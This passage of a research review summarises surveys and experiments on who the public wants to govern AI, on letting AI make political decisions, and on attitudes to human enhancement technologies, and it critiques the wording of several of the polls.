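The low score for an international body looks inconsistent with the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, in which international scientific organizations ranked first as the choice to make decisions about superhuman AI. The labels may explain much of the difference, because the Institute's poll mentioned scientists while the other poll mentioned the United Nations, which many Americans already have opinions about. Support for an international body might therefore vary quite a bit depending on what its advocates call it.

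"Independent experts" also describes a kind of person without specifying an institution. Somebody has to appoint and pay them, and only a government can force a company to obey them. Some of the 48% who chose this option may mainly have wanted to keep out both politicians and companies. Their choice would probably become something like the federal agency, which attracted fewer people once it was labeled "federal".

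In the same poll, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, up six points since December 2025, and 12% wanted less. Majorities of Democrats (74%), Republicans (61%) and independents (56%) wanted more, as did 57% of people who said they love the technology.

Many Americans who want more regulation of AI don't trust the government that would regulate it. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 adults in October. 71% did not trust big tech companies at all to act in society's best interest on data centers, and 59% said the same about the national government. Yet 76% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. At least 35% must therefore have wanted more AI regulation from a government they didn't trust at all on data centers. That can be reasonable, because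 a government may be the only body strong enough to restrain companies that people trust even less.

A June 2026 survey of 1,690 adults shows the same difference between who people think should decide and whom they trust. According to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), 49% said the US government should have the final say when it disagrees with AI companies about safety, and 15% said the companies should. Support for the government was almost identical among Democrats (53%) and Republicans (52%). But only 30% trusted the government more than Anthropic to judge whether a model is safe, while 14% trusted Anthropic more and over half chose neither. At least 19% of the sample would therefore give the government the final say without trusting its judgment more than Anthropic's. They may think a government has the right to decide because voters can remove it, whether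 or not it understands the technology.

The government and Anthropic were in a public dispute over a new model at the time, which could have affected the comparison. Republicans were the most likely to side with the government, by 38% to 9%. Majorities were larger on the broader questions. Eighty-one percent said the government should be able to block a system's release if it finds that the system poses a risk, and 89% wanted independent third parties to review the most powerful models.

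Only 9% of respondents in the Verasight survey thought AI companies' proposals for regulation were genuine attempts to protect the public, while 43% thought they were designed mainly to benefit the companies. A transition plan written by an AI lab may therefore need an outside sponsor, even if its content is popular.

Support also depends on whether "the government" means an institution or the people currently running it. Tech Oversight (2026), an advocacy group critical of the largest technology companies, polled 1,800 registered voters in December 2025. Respondents favored letting states pass their own AI rules by two to one. When asked about the Trump administration by name, 36% trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to regulate AI in a way that protects the public, while 55% trusted it not a lot or not at all. Americans have little confidence in either party to manage AI, according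 to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

Low trust in government might weaken support for strict measures, but the evidence conflicts. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used US data from 2023 and found that people who trusted the government more were more likely to support both slowing AI development and banning advanced systems. People who trusted AI companies more were less likely to support restrictions. Lundgren and Tallberg, however, found no link between trust in government and agreement that AI "requires regulation". The different questions probably explain part of the conflict. A ban needs a government to enforce it, whereas someone who agrees that AI requires regulation could have self-regulation by companies in mind. In the seven-country data, people who trusted government more did more strongly prefer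 rules written by governments.

### Whether people want a say

Most Americans feel that they have little influence over AI. Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026), a May survey of 1,000 adults, found that 49% felt they had no say at all in how companies and government develop and regulate AI. Another 30% felt they did not have much say, and 7% felt they had very much. The survey also found that 63% agreed that AI mainly benefits wealthy investors and big corporations, "not ordinary Americans".

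The 63% comes from an agree-disagree question, so it is probably somewhat high. The figures on influence lack a comparison with other policy areas. Most people might also report having little say over interest rates or the approval of new drugs, and be content with that. The survey measured whether people feel they have influence but not whether they want more of it.

In a September 2026 poll, Democratic and Republican voters agreed that the American public should decide the future of AI, rather than billionaires in Silicon Valley, according to *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) in Semafor. The poll surveyed 1,502 registered voters for a new organization founded by the New York legislator Alex Bores. Bores co-wrote the state's AI safety law and then lost a race for Congress, in which a campaign group funded partly by AI industry figures spent more than $7.6 million against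 him (Gioino, 2026, *Give the American people a say in how AI develops*). His nonprofit, Who Decides, has raised $10 million and works with organizations that Democrats already trust.

Voters choosing between themselves and billionaires unsurprisingly chose themselves. Knowing whether they preferred Congress, a referendum or an expert agency would be more informative, since any of these could be described as the public deciding. Their choice does suggest that a plan leaving the main decisions to company founders would be easy to campaign against.

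People may also want a say without making an effort to get one. In the same poll, AI came last among 13 issues that voters said they cared about. Navigator Research found that the share of Americans who put AI among the top five priorities for the president and Congress tripled from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026. AI was then level with crime and taxes, but far behind inflation and the cost of living, at 61%.

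### Who should own AI and share the gains

Pollsters have rarely asked directly who should control a superintelligent system once it exists. The Future of Life Institute's ranking was about who should decide whether and how to develop one. The question of control is also hard to ask people who doubt that humans could control such a system, as most voters did in the September 2026 poll that Mousicos reported.

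The closest evidence is on who should own AI companies. In its June survey, Verasight asked about proposed legislation that would make AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public. Respondents were randomly assigned to a version that named Senator Bernie Sanders as the sponsor or one that named no sponsor. Without a named sponsor, 69% supported the idea, including 82% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans. With Sanders named, support was 64% overall and 48% among Republicans. The 5-point overall difference is close to what chance could produce with about 845 people per version. The 11-point difference among Republicans is in the expected direction and suggests that support would shrink in a partisan campaign.

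Sanders's bill concerns control of AI companies as well as money. According to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, the bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies, payable in shares, and an Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund. Sanders argues that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". Whoever votes half of a company's shares can usually influence its main decisions, including how fast it develops new systems. Supporters in the survey may have been thinking only of a share of the profits.

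The question behind the 69% figure also described a benefit without mentioning any drawbacks. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, lists objections that opponents would raise, such as property rights and the effect on investment, and notes that forecasts of job losses are disputed. She adds that the wording may have affected the result. A question that mentioned court battles or falling pension funds would be a better guide to how the proposal would fare in Congress.

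Blue Rose Research asked about a different way of sharing the gains, and nearly 60% preferred federal help for workers who lose their jobs to AI over incentives for American companies to out-compete the rest of the world, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find*. The second option came with a warning that companies might profit while eliminating American jobs, which probably lowered its support. Still, both results fit the belief that the gains are going to the wrong people.

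In these questions, only Americans would receive a share. The answers don't show whether Americans would share the gains of superintelligence with people in other countries, or whether those people would accept an American fund as the owner.

### A few companies or one state

Americans would probably object if a few companies built superintelligence and decided among themselves how to use it. Few trust the companies to judge safety or regulate themselves, and in the Future of Life Institute's poll most people considered concentrated power a reason not to build superhuman AI. The objection is weaker if companies build it but someone else has the final say, because the polls on blocking releases and independent review are based on the premise that companies will keep developing models.

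Other countries may not share this distrust. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people in the seven countries they studied generally trusted technology companies more than government, especially in India and South Africa. Respondents there may have been thinking of phone makers and messaging services rather than laboratories trying to build superintelligence, and they might feel differently about a foreign company with that much power.

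There is much less evidence on control by one state. In the experiment, "national level" meant that each country would regulate AI at home, not that one country would hold a superintelligent system the others lack. Chinese respondents who preferred national rules and Americans who were indifferent between national and international rules were not asked whether they would accept a monopoly held by the other country. People in the other five countries preferred international rules by 3 to 7 points, which is modest support for shared authority, but they were answering questions about workplaces, policing and war. To find out more, a pollster would need to ask people in several countries to choose between a superintelligence project run by the United States, one run by China, one run jointly, and no project at all.

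## Surveys and experiments on letting AI make political decisions

A government that had advanced AI under control could still let it do some of the governing. Academic surveys in Germany, Britain and Japan have found that support drops as AI gets more authority, and few people want it to decide in place of politicians. Some polls have reported far more support, including one in which 41% of young American voters would give AI control of most public policy. Those polls combined giving AI power and removing politicians in one question, so they are weaker evidence that people want AI to govern than the headlines suggest.

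### Three degrees of delegation

Governments can give AI three levels of responsibility. In administration, software applies rules that politicians have made, for example by checking tax returns for missing entries. As an adviser, AI might estimate how a rent cap would affect the supply of housing before members of parliament vote on it. At the third level, AI could decide in their place and set the cap itself. Voters who dislike a rent cap can vote out the politicians who passed it, even if those politicians followed AI advice, but there might be nobody to vote out if AI had set the cap.

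König (2022), in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government*, asked 1,115 Germans aged 18 to 74 about all three degrees. Respondents from an online panel rated six uses of AI on a five-point scale:

- Administration: carrying out routine tasks, and carrying out complex ones.
- Advice: informing political decisions, for instance in ministries, and assisting members of parliament.
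- Deciding: taking decisions that politicians would otherwise take, and competing in elections.

Average support was above the midpoint only for using AI in routine administrative tasks. Support fell as AI's authority rose. About 10% of respondents scored 3 or higher on letting AI decide in place of politicians, and some of those were neutral, since 3 is the midpoint. Respondents had just read about real cases of AI assisting or replacing professionals outside politics, so the low support wasn't due to a lack of examples.

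### Britain and Japan

*Democracy by algorithm?* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025) reports a survey of online panels in Britain and Japan in November 2024. Respondents rated their support for two uses of AI over the next few years: helping members of parliament make better decisions, and "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians". They answered on a scale from 1 ("Do not support at all") to 5 ("Support completely"). The table gives the average scores of the 990 British and 2,117 Japanese respondents in the analysis.

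| Country | AI helping members of parliament | AI or robots deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 2.12 | 1.40 |
| Japan | 2.48 | 2.21 |

All four averages are below the midpoint. Nearly four in five Britons gave the lowest possible score to AI that makes decisions, and almost half gave that score to AI that only helps members of parliament. Japanese respondents were less hostile and distinguished less between the two roles.

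The word "robots" may have lowered support for AI deciding, since it suggests a physical machine holding office more than a piece of software. The analysis also excluded people who said "don't know" or skipped a question, which removed about 25% of the original British sample and 19% of the Japanese one. The averages therefore mostly describe people who had an opinion or were willing to give one.

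In both countries, support for both uses was higher among people who saw AI as beneficial and lower among people who were scared of it. British graduates were more supportive than other Britons of AI helping members of parliament. But when Pickering and colleagues controlled for general attitudes to AI, graduates were less supportive than other Britons of AI making the decisions. Right-leaning Britons were more supportive of both uses, while ideology made no detectable difference in Japan.

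### What people want from democracy

König also tested whether people's idea of democracy affects how much authority they would give AI. He reasoned that AI optimizes toward goals someone has already set, while much of democratic politics is debate about which goals to set. He therefore expected people who value that debate to object to AI making decisions, and people who mainly want good results to mind it less.

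He measured support for five ideas of democracy:

- In liberal democracy, competing views matter and citizens can keep challenging decisions.
- In technocracy, experts find the best policy.
- In populism, politics carries out the one true will of the people as directly as possible.
- In post-democracy, citizens leave professional politicians to get on with governing.
- In majoritarian relativism, all preferences are equally valid and government follows whatever most people want at the time.

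These ideas were largely irrelevant to support for AI in administration or as an adviser. Optimism about AI outside politics was by far the best predictor of that support. This suggests that people who have good experiences with AI at work or at home may come to accept it in a tax office or a ministry.

For views on letting AI make the decisions, optimism mattered less than half as much, and people's ideas of democracy mattered more. Supporters of liberal democracy and of populism were less willing to let AI decide, while supporters of post-democracy and majoritarian relativism were more willing. Support for technocracy made no clear difference, although König had expected technocracy's supporters to welcome AI. He suggests that people who want experts in charge are thinking of human experts.

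The findings fit König's reasoning, but his model accounts for only 16% of the variation in support for AI deciding, compared with 41% for AI in administration and 35% for AI as an adviser. When he combined all six uses into a single scale, the link with liberal democracy was no longer statistically significant.

### Sharing decisions with AI

People seem fairly open to arrangements in which AI and politicians decide together. In an experiment reported in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (2020), Starke and Lünich varied how much of the European Union's decision-making went to algorithms. Participants considered the existing arrangements the most democratic, but they rated joint decisions by politicians and AI no worse on the quality of the process and of the outcome. They judged decisions by AI alone the least legitimate in every respect.

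*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which more than 60% of respondents would approve of giving AI 25% of the weight in decisions and politicians 75%. They may not have realized how much power this could give AI. If AI held 25 of the 100 votes in a parliament, politicians would need 51 of their 75 votes, or 68%, to pass anything it opposed.

Voters have had very few chances to act on such views. In Tama City, a Tokyo suburb of 150,000 people, a mayoral candidate who promised to govern by AI won thousands of votes in 2018. The "AI mayor" received only 516 in 2022. Both elections took place before chatbots became widespread, and a novelty candidate can lose support simply by running again, so the results are weak evidence of what voters would do now.

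### The poll of young American voters

The 41% comes from a poll of 1,496 likely US voters aged 18 to 39, taken from October 31 to November 2, 2025. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025) lists three proposals:

| Proposal | Support | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI controls most public policy | 41% | 49% | 10% |
| AI determines people's rights | 36% | 56% | 9% |
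| AI controls the world's largest militaries | 35% | 56% | 9% |

More people opposed each proposal than supported it, and opponents felt more strongly. 20% strongly supported the public policy proposal and 34% strongly opposed it.

Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025) includes a question on whether, "if AI continues to improve", respondents would support a proposal to "take power away from most human lawmakers" and give an advanced AI system "the authority to control the majority of public policy ...". The question's preamble stated that advances in AI had caused some "to suggest that AI take a more influential role in society", and that "many Americans are unhappy with the effectiveness of federal and state government officials", as well as with agencies and politicians.

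Each question gave respondents a reason to support the proposal but no reason to oppose it. The question on rights began, "Many Americans are dissatisfied with the U.S. Constitution and the Supreme Court." It proposed revising the Constitution so that AI would have "the authority to determine the rights that belong to individuals and families", including rights on speech, religion and property. The question on militaries mentioned the war in Ukraine and gave the plan's purpose as "reducing the number of people who die from war".

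The Heartland Institute, whose center for emerging issues says it defends liberty and free-market capitalism, sponsored the poll. Rasmussen's results page also names StoppingSocialism.com as a partner. Heartland opposed the proposals. In its *Heartland/Rasmussen Poll* (2025), Donald Kendal, the center's director, called the results "stunning" and warned of an "AI strong man mentality" among the young. High support for the proposals helped make that warning newsworthy.

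The American poll's age limit also matters, because headlines can easily say "voters" instead of "young voters", and a poll of all American voters would probably have found less support. In Pickering and colleagues' survey, older respondents in both countries were less willing to let AI decide. The American poll found a similar pattern within its narrow age range, with 40% of voters aged 18 to 24 willing to give AI control of the militaries, compared with 30% of those aged 35 to 39.

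### A wish for AI rule or distrust of politicians

Kendal attributed the result to young people's distrust of institutions, which he said they see as so broken that AI could hardly do worse. That is plausible, but his poll can't confirm it, because respondents who wanted to take power away from Congress could say so only by giving it to AI. A pollster could separate distrust of Congress from support for AI by leaving the sentence about unhappy Americans out of half the interviews and offering other replacements for today's lawmakers, such as independent experts, a citizens' assembly or politicians with enhanced abilities.

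A well-known European survey by IE University in Spain had the same problem. As König points out, it asked about both reducing the number of members of parliament and giving those seats to an AI, so anyone who wanted a smaller parliament had a reason to agree. Proto Thema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms survey shows* (2021) reports that 66% of Spaniards and 59% of Italians supported the idea. Oscar Jonsson, one of the researchers, thought this reflected a general belief that politics is getting worse and that politicians are to blame.

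About 45% of Germans approved of IE University's proposal, which also offered fewer politicians. Only about 10% of König's German respondents scored 3 or higher for AI deciding in politicians' place, a question that didn't include that offer. The difference in wording might explain much of the gap, but the surveys also used different samples and scales.

There is only weak evidence that the people who trust government least are the most supportive of letting AI decide, as they should be if distrust drives that support. König found that people who were less satisfied with democracy were somewhat more willing to let AI decide, but political discontent explained very little overall. In Britain, Pickering and colleagues found no link between trust in government and support for AI deciding. In Japan, people who trusted the government more were more supportive. Surprisingly, 55% of self-described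 conservatives in the Heartland poll backed AI control of public policy, even though the president was a Republican. They may have been thinking of Congress and federal agencies, or agreeing with a question that criticized government.

Distrust could still matter more than these links suggest. LMU Munich's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026) reports that researchers at the universities of Munich and Vienna found that people who see AI as replacing human labor become less satisfied with democracy. Those people probably don't want AI to govern them, so counting them among the dissatisfied could hide a preference for AI among people who are dissatisfied for other reasons.

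On this evidence, distrust of politicians explains why people agree with survey statements that criticize politicians or propose removing them better than it explains who wants AI in charge. The 41% is probably a mixture of protest, curiosity and some real support for AI rule, with real support likely by far the smallest part.

People can also think AI would make better decisions than their politicians without wanting to put it in charge. The Collective Intelligence Project, which surveys people worldwide about AI, found that 58% trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* draws on more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. The project reports that in one later round with 1,103 participants, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. Yet CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More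 That Government And Social Media* (2026) reports that only 3.7% were willing to let AI make the actual choice.

The share of people who thought AI could do better than politicians was about ten times the share who would let it choose. Doing better than politicians is a low standard, and respondents trusted family doctors and public research institutions more than chatbots. Participants also strongly preferred AI that helps them understand issues and make their own decisions, which is consistent with Fortune's report that 8 in 10 Americans want AI kept under human control.

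### Efficiency and the feeling of control

Even AI that only handles paperwork can make people feel less in control of their government. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, showed this in a factorial experiment, a kind of vignette experiment that varies several features of the case. Their 1,198 British participants came from the online panel Prolific. Each read three descriptions, one about taxes, one about welfare benefits and one about bail, in random order. For each subject, the researchers randomly assigned one of five versions:

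- Human officials do the work.
- AI does it and brings benefits such as speed and lower costs.
- AI brings the same benefits, but the state has lost the expertise to manage without it.
- AI brings the same benefits, but citizens can hardly challenge its decisions.
- AI brings the same benefits, but nobody can tell how it decides.

Trust in government averaged 3.21 among people who read about human officials and 3.71 among people who read only about AI's benefits. But the feeling of lost control also rose, from 4.14 to about 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7. The share who wanted the state to use more AI fell by about half, to 23%. Wuttke and colleagues think the AI in the description had already met most of that demand.

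The descriptions of risks had much larger effects. The feeling of lost control rose to 5.43 both when people read that the state depended on AI and when they read that the system was opaque, and to 5.36 when they read that decisions were hard to challenge. Trust fell below its level for human officials in all three cases, although these descriptions listed the same benefits. Between 66% and 71% of people who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI.

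The gain in trust may come more from faster service than from AI. The tax description with human officials included tedious checks, careless mistakes and late refunds, and no version described human officials who worked quickly. One of the two questions on trust was also about whether the government could make "quick and good decisions", so describing fast service would almost certainly raise the score. The increased sense of lost control is harder to explain this way, because it appeared even though the service had improved.

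The risk descriptions used strong language, and one version of the tax story ended with a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". The large drops therefore show how people respond to a vivid account of AI going wrong. They might not react the same way to a government that introduced AI gradually and kept enough staff to hear appeals. But its opponents could use similar language, and a scandal would give them real examples.

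### An AI boss and facts about AI

As more people deal with AI in daily life, their views on its use in government might change. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) summarizes a field experiment by Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv that tested this on American workers. They began recruiting in February 2023 on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and 1,502 people completed the study.

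After an opening survey, the workers learned whether their task would pay $3 or $1. Some read that an algorithm had made the choice, and others that a named staff member had. In fact the researchers assigned both the pay and the supposed decision-maker at random. Everyone did the same work, which was to read eight comments and rate their tone. Depending on the group, the comments were mostly positive about AI, mostly negative about AI, or about fashion.

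Four to seven days later, what looked like a different employer asked the workers whether predictive algorithms should replace human officials in decisions such as where to send police patrols, who gets food stamps and who gets parole. Having an AI boss had made no detectable difference to their answers, whether the algorithm had given them the better-paid task or the worse one. Yet people with an AI boss had been less satisfied and had put in less effort, so they had noticed it.

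Positive comments about AI raised support by 0.043 to 0.045 points on the scale that combined all the decisions, while the estimated effect of an AI boss was never above 0.010. The comments had the clearest effect on some specific decisions, such as where to step up enforcement against illegal construction. Workers who read about AI's benefits were 12 percentage points more likely to support using it for this decision than workers who read about fashion, and those who read about its risks were 8 points less likely. Positive comments also persuaded people who were initially skeptical of AI.

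Margalit and Raviv see a chance, perhaps a temporary one, to build broad support for rules that serve the public. Democrats and Republicans in their sample had similar views on AI in government, and people may become harder to persuade once the parties take opposing sides.

One short job under an algorithm is also weak evidence of how years of living with AI might affect people's views. Only 15% of the workers were familiar with ChatGPT when the study began, and many people now use AI daily. All the decisions in the study were administrative, and the comments had little effect on support for AI making the most serious ones, such as parole and restraining orders, where support was lowest to begin with. If people see decisions about rights or war as at least that serious, evidence that AI is accurate may do little to persuade them to let it decide.

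## Surveys and experiments on allowing human enhancement

Surveys have found very different levels of support for banning human enhancement. In 2023, 71% of Americans who had an opinion supported a global ban on "AI-enhanced humans". In 2025, only about 6% of respondents wanted to prohibit the specific technology that researchers had just described to them, and about half said they would use it. The other answers available and how clearly respondents could picture the technology probably explain more of the difference than a change of opinion does.

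### Pew's surveys of 2016 and 2022

In 2016, Pew Research Center surveyed 4,726 US adults about three possible technologies: gene editing to give babies a much lower risk of serious disease, a brain chip to improve concentration and information processing, and synthetic blood to increase speed, strength and stamina. Majorities were very or somewhat worried about brain chips (69%), gene editing (68%) and synthetic blood (63%). In a separate question, 49% were enthusiastic about gene editing, so at least 17% were both worried and enthusiastic.

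People were most willing to use gene editing, the technology closest to medicine. About half (48%) would want it for their own baby, but 66% would not want a brain chip and 63% would not want synthetic blood. Most (73%) also said that brain chips would increase inequality because only the wealthy could get them at first.

*AI and Human Enhancement* (Rainie, Funk and colleagues, 2022) reported on a second survey, which Pew conducted in November 2021. This time 56% thought that widespread use of brain chips for faster thinking would be a bad idea for society, 13% thought it would be a good idea, and the rest weren't sure. Most people (78%) would not want a chip themselves. Women were more likely than men to refuse one, and about eight in ten white evangelical Protestants thought this use of brain chips would be meddling with nature. The share refusing a chip was 12 points higher than in 2016,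 but Pew had changed its description of the chip, so opposition may not have grown.

Both surveys predate two widely reported medical firsts. In December 2023, US regulators approved the first therapy based on CRISPR, a tool for editing DNA, and in January 2024 the company Neuralink first implanted its brain-computer interface in a person (Immordino, Macis and colleagues, *Human Enhancement Technologies*, 2026).

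### The AIMS survey

The Sentience Institute, a research group which studies AI systems that appear to have minds, asks Americans about advanced AI and altered humans in the same questionnaire. Its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey began in 2021. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) reports the results of a supplement conducted from May to July 2023, in which 1,099 adults said how far they agreed with statements such as "I support a global ban on the development of AI-enhanced humans."

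The table shows the share of respondents who agreed at least somewhat, excluding those with no opinion. The figures come from a Sentience Institute summary, except the last, which is 100% minus the 59% who opposed uploading. Sentience here means the capacity for experiences such as happiness and suffering.

| What respondents supported | Share |
|---|---|
| Banning artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans | 63% |
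| A global ban on data centers large enough to train smarter-than-human AI | 64% |
| A global ban on developing sentience in AI | 70% |
| A global ban on developing AI-enhanced humans | 71% |
| A global ban on developing robot-human hybrids | 72% |
| Humans uploading their minds into computers | 41% |

On these figures, somewhat more Americans would ban enhanced humans than would ban superintelligence. But the researchers didn't define "AI-enhanced humans" or "robot-human hybrids". The institute places people with AI-powered hearing aids on the same continuum as RoboCop. It presumes respondents were thinking of futuristic cases, and they probably were, since few people would want to ban hearing aids. Even so, respondents may have pictured different cases, such as a soldier with mechanical arms or an office worker with a memory chip.

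Fewer people opposed mind uploading, which is odd because it would change a person far more than a memory chip would. The wording of the statements may explain this. Agreeing with the statement on enhanced humans meant opposing them, whereas agreeing with the one on uploading meant supporting it. A general tendency to agree would therefore raise measured opposition to enhanced humans and lower it for uploading. Rejecting a statement of support is also a weaker position than wanting a ban.

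The questionnaire allows an estimate of this tendency to agree. 71% agreed with a statement supporting government regulation that slows AI development, and 37% agreed with a statement opposing it, although consistent answers would have produced 29%. Splitting the 8-point difference evenly between the two statements puts real support at about 67%, so the tendency to agree added roughly 4 points. The same correction would reduce support for banning enhanced humans to 67% and raise opposition to uploading to 63%, leaving them only 4 points apart.

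Someone might oppose creating uploads and still want laws to protect any that existed. In the first AIMS survey, respondents expressed more moral concern for exact digital copies of human brains than for AI video game characters.

### Why the AIMS figures differ

*Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) reports the survey's first wave, conducted with 1,232 adults in November and December 2021. In it, 63% supported a ban on AI-enhanced humans and 65% a ban on robot-human hybrids. Published AIMS figures for bans on sentient AI and altered humans range from 58% to 72%, but the 58% is support for banning AI sentience and doesn't measure opinion on enhanced humans.

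That leaves a rise from 63% in 2021 to 71% in the 2023 supplement. The results on banning AI sentience suggest that differences between the surveys may explain some of this rise. Support for that ban was 58% in late 2021 and 62% in the main survey of April and May 2023, but 70% in the supplement that began in May 2023. The two 2023 surveys were only weeks apart and drew on similar panels, so the 8-point difference is unlikely to reflect a change in opinion.

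The surrounding questions are a more likely cause. The main survey focused on how people should treat sentient AIs, while the supplement focused on risk and included a statement that AI is likely to cause human extinction. People who have just thought about extinction may be more willing to support bans. If this also affected the question on enhanced humans, most of the rise from 63% to 71% came from the questionnaire. Opinion changed little in the main survey. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) found statistically significant changes in only nine of 93 comparisons between 2021 and 2023, and support for banning AI sentience wasn't one of them.

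The researchers left "no opinion" answers out of the percentages both times, so excluding them doesn't explain the rise. It does make every AIMS percentage higher than the share of the whole sample. If one in five respondents had no opinion, for instance, a reported 71% would be about 57% of everyone asked.

The percentages also count mild agreement the same as strong agreement. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reported on a later wave, from November and December 2024. It averaged each person's answers about bans on sentient AI, AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids, using a scale from 1 to 7 on which 4 meant no opinion and 5 meant "somewhat" agree. A nationally representative sample of 1,099 adults averaged 4.82. Support for these bans was therefore broad but not very strong, and much of it might disappear if opponents argued for enhancement.

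In the same study, the researchers also gave the questions to 1,510 people on Prolific, the panel that Wuttke and colleagues used for their experiment on AI in government. Support for banning sentient AI was 57% in the Prolific sample and 66% in the representative sample. Differences in characteristics such as age, income and exposure to AI explained only about 8% of the gap between the samples on the three bans combined. Results from two panels can therefore differ considerably even after researchers adjust for such characteristics.

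Newer data should help show whether these attitudes have lasted. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions a further AIMS wave and a supplement in 2025 but gives no results on the bans.

### An experiment with specific technologies

Immordino and colleagues took a different approach in October 2025. In a vignette experiment with 5,556 US adults, they described one technology to each person and asked about using it and regulating it. They recruited respondents through a commercial survey company, with quotas to match the census on gender, age, race, education and region. Each description combined four features at random:

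- The benefit was cosmetic (younger-looking skin), medical (resistance to respiratory infections) or productive (better memory and concentration, with better career prospects).
- The method was an implant, a gene edit that affected only the person treated, or a gene edit that their children would inherit.
- The purpose was to restore an ability to its normal level or to raise it above normal.
- The risk was a 1% chance of side effects, which were either mild and temporary, such as a rash, or severe and long-lasting, such as neurological damage.

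These features make 36 combinations. For example, one person might read about an implant that restores memory lost through injury, with a small risk of a rash. Another might read about an inheritable gene edit that raises immunity well above normal, with a small risk of nerve damage.

The researchers also excluded the 13% of people who failed at least two of four true-or-false questions about what they had read. The correct answer was always "true", so this check would have missed anyone who agreed with everything.

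Overall, 53% said they would adopt the technology if they could get it today. The next table shows how each feature changed the answers when the other features stayed the same. The first two columns are in percentage points, and the last two are in points on scales from 0 to 10. An asterisk marks an effect that is not distinguishable from zero at the 95% level.

| Change in the description | Would adopt | Would refuse at any benefit | Desired regulation | Ethical concern |
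|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical instead of cosmetic | +10.4 | not asked for cosmetic | +0.16 | +0.07* |
| Productive instead of cosmetic | +5.2 | not asked for cosmetic | −1.05 | +0.53 |
| Inheritable gene edit instead of implant | +3.2 | −1.7* | +0.15* | +0.32 |
| Non-inheritable gene edit instead of implant | +4.5 | −1.8* | −0.12* | −0.05* |
| Severe side effects instead of mild | −5.2 | +3.5 | +0.22 | +0.25 |
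| Enhancing instead of restorative | −5.5 | +8.2 | +0.16 | +0.24 |

Changing the purpose from treatment to enhancement put off about as many people as changing the possible side effect from a rash to neurological damage. This shows that people care whether a technology is used for treatment or enhancement, even when the technology is the same. But it may also show how little they care about a 1% risk. If the chance of severe side effects had been 10%, risk would probably have mattered much more than purpose.

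The effect of purpose was largest for productive uses, at about 8 points, and nearly as large for medical ones. For cosmetic uses it was about 2 points and could have been due to chance. Many people already try to look younger than they are, so a technology that helps them do it may not seem like going too far.

People were slightly more willing to accept a gene edit than an implant for themselves, even if their children would inherit the change. But inheritance raised ethical concern, which suggests that people worry about future generations without thinking that their own choice would do much harm.

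The 53% probably overstates how many people would use such technologies. Respondents answered before anyone mentioned a price, and many were keen on technology. Between 45% and 50% rated themselves at least 7 out of 10 on statements such as being among the first of their peers to try new technologies.

The results for memory implants also look high compared with Pew's. The estimates imply that about 48% would adopt an implant that raised memory above normal, but only about one in five in Pew's 2021 survey would want a brain chip. Immordino and colleagues described a small device "on or within the body" and mentioned career benefits, which sounds more appealing than a computer chip in the brain.

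### Refusing at any benefit

People who turned down a medical or productive technology could then move a slider to show how much benefit would change their minds, up to ten more years of healthy life or a doubled salary. They could instead tick a box to say they would refuse regardless of the benefit.

About 28% of everyone who read about these two kinds of technology ticked the box, with about 22% doing so for medical uses and 33% for productive ones. They made up roughly half of those who first declined a medical technology and two-thirds of those who first declined a productive one.

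An enhancing purpose increased this refusal more than twice as much as severe side effects did. Immordino and colleagues think that many of these people hold a protected value, a principle they won't give up for any gain. The participants' explanations partly support this. People who would never adopt an implant mentioned moral boundaries, human nature or religion in 26% of their explanations, more than five times the rate among people who would. If the researchers are right, proving that memory implants are safe would win over some opponents, but a large group would still refuse them.

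The 28% is probably still too high an estimate of permanent refusal. The slider stopped at ten years, so people who wanted twenty had to tick the box. Ticking a box was also easier than working out a number. Of those who refused, 18% mentioned safety and side effects, so some of them might reconsider after a technology had been in use for a few decades.

Most people who would refuse the technology themselves did not want to forbid it to others. On a scale from no regulation to total prohibition, about 44% of the whole sample chose strict regulation, which would keep the technology legal but tightly controlled, for example through clinical trials and ethical oversight. Another 32% chose moderate regulation, with standards for safety, effectiveness and informed consent. About 15% chose minimal rules, 3% chose no rules, and 6% chose prohibition. Among those who would never adopt the technology,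 however large the benefit, about 13% wanted to prohibit it.

### The puzzle of productivity

Respondents had the most ethical concern about technologies to improve memory and concentration, but wanted the least regulation of them. For these technologies, 41% reported significant concern, compared with 35% for cosmetic and 34% for medical ones. Desired regulation was about one point lower than for cosmetic technologies, nearly five times the difference that severe side effects made.

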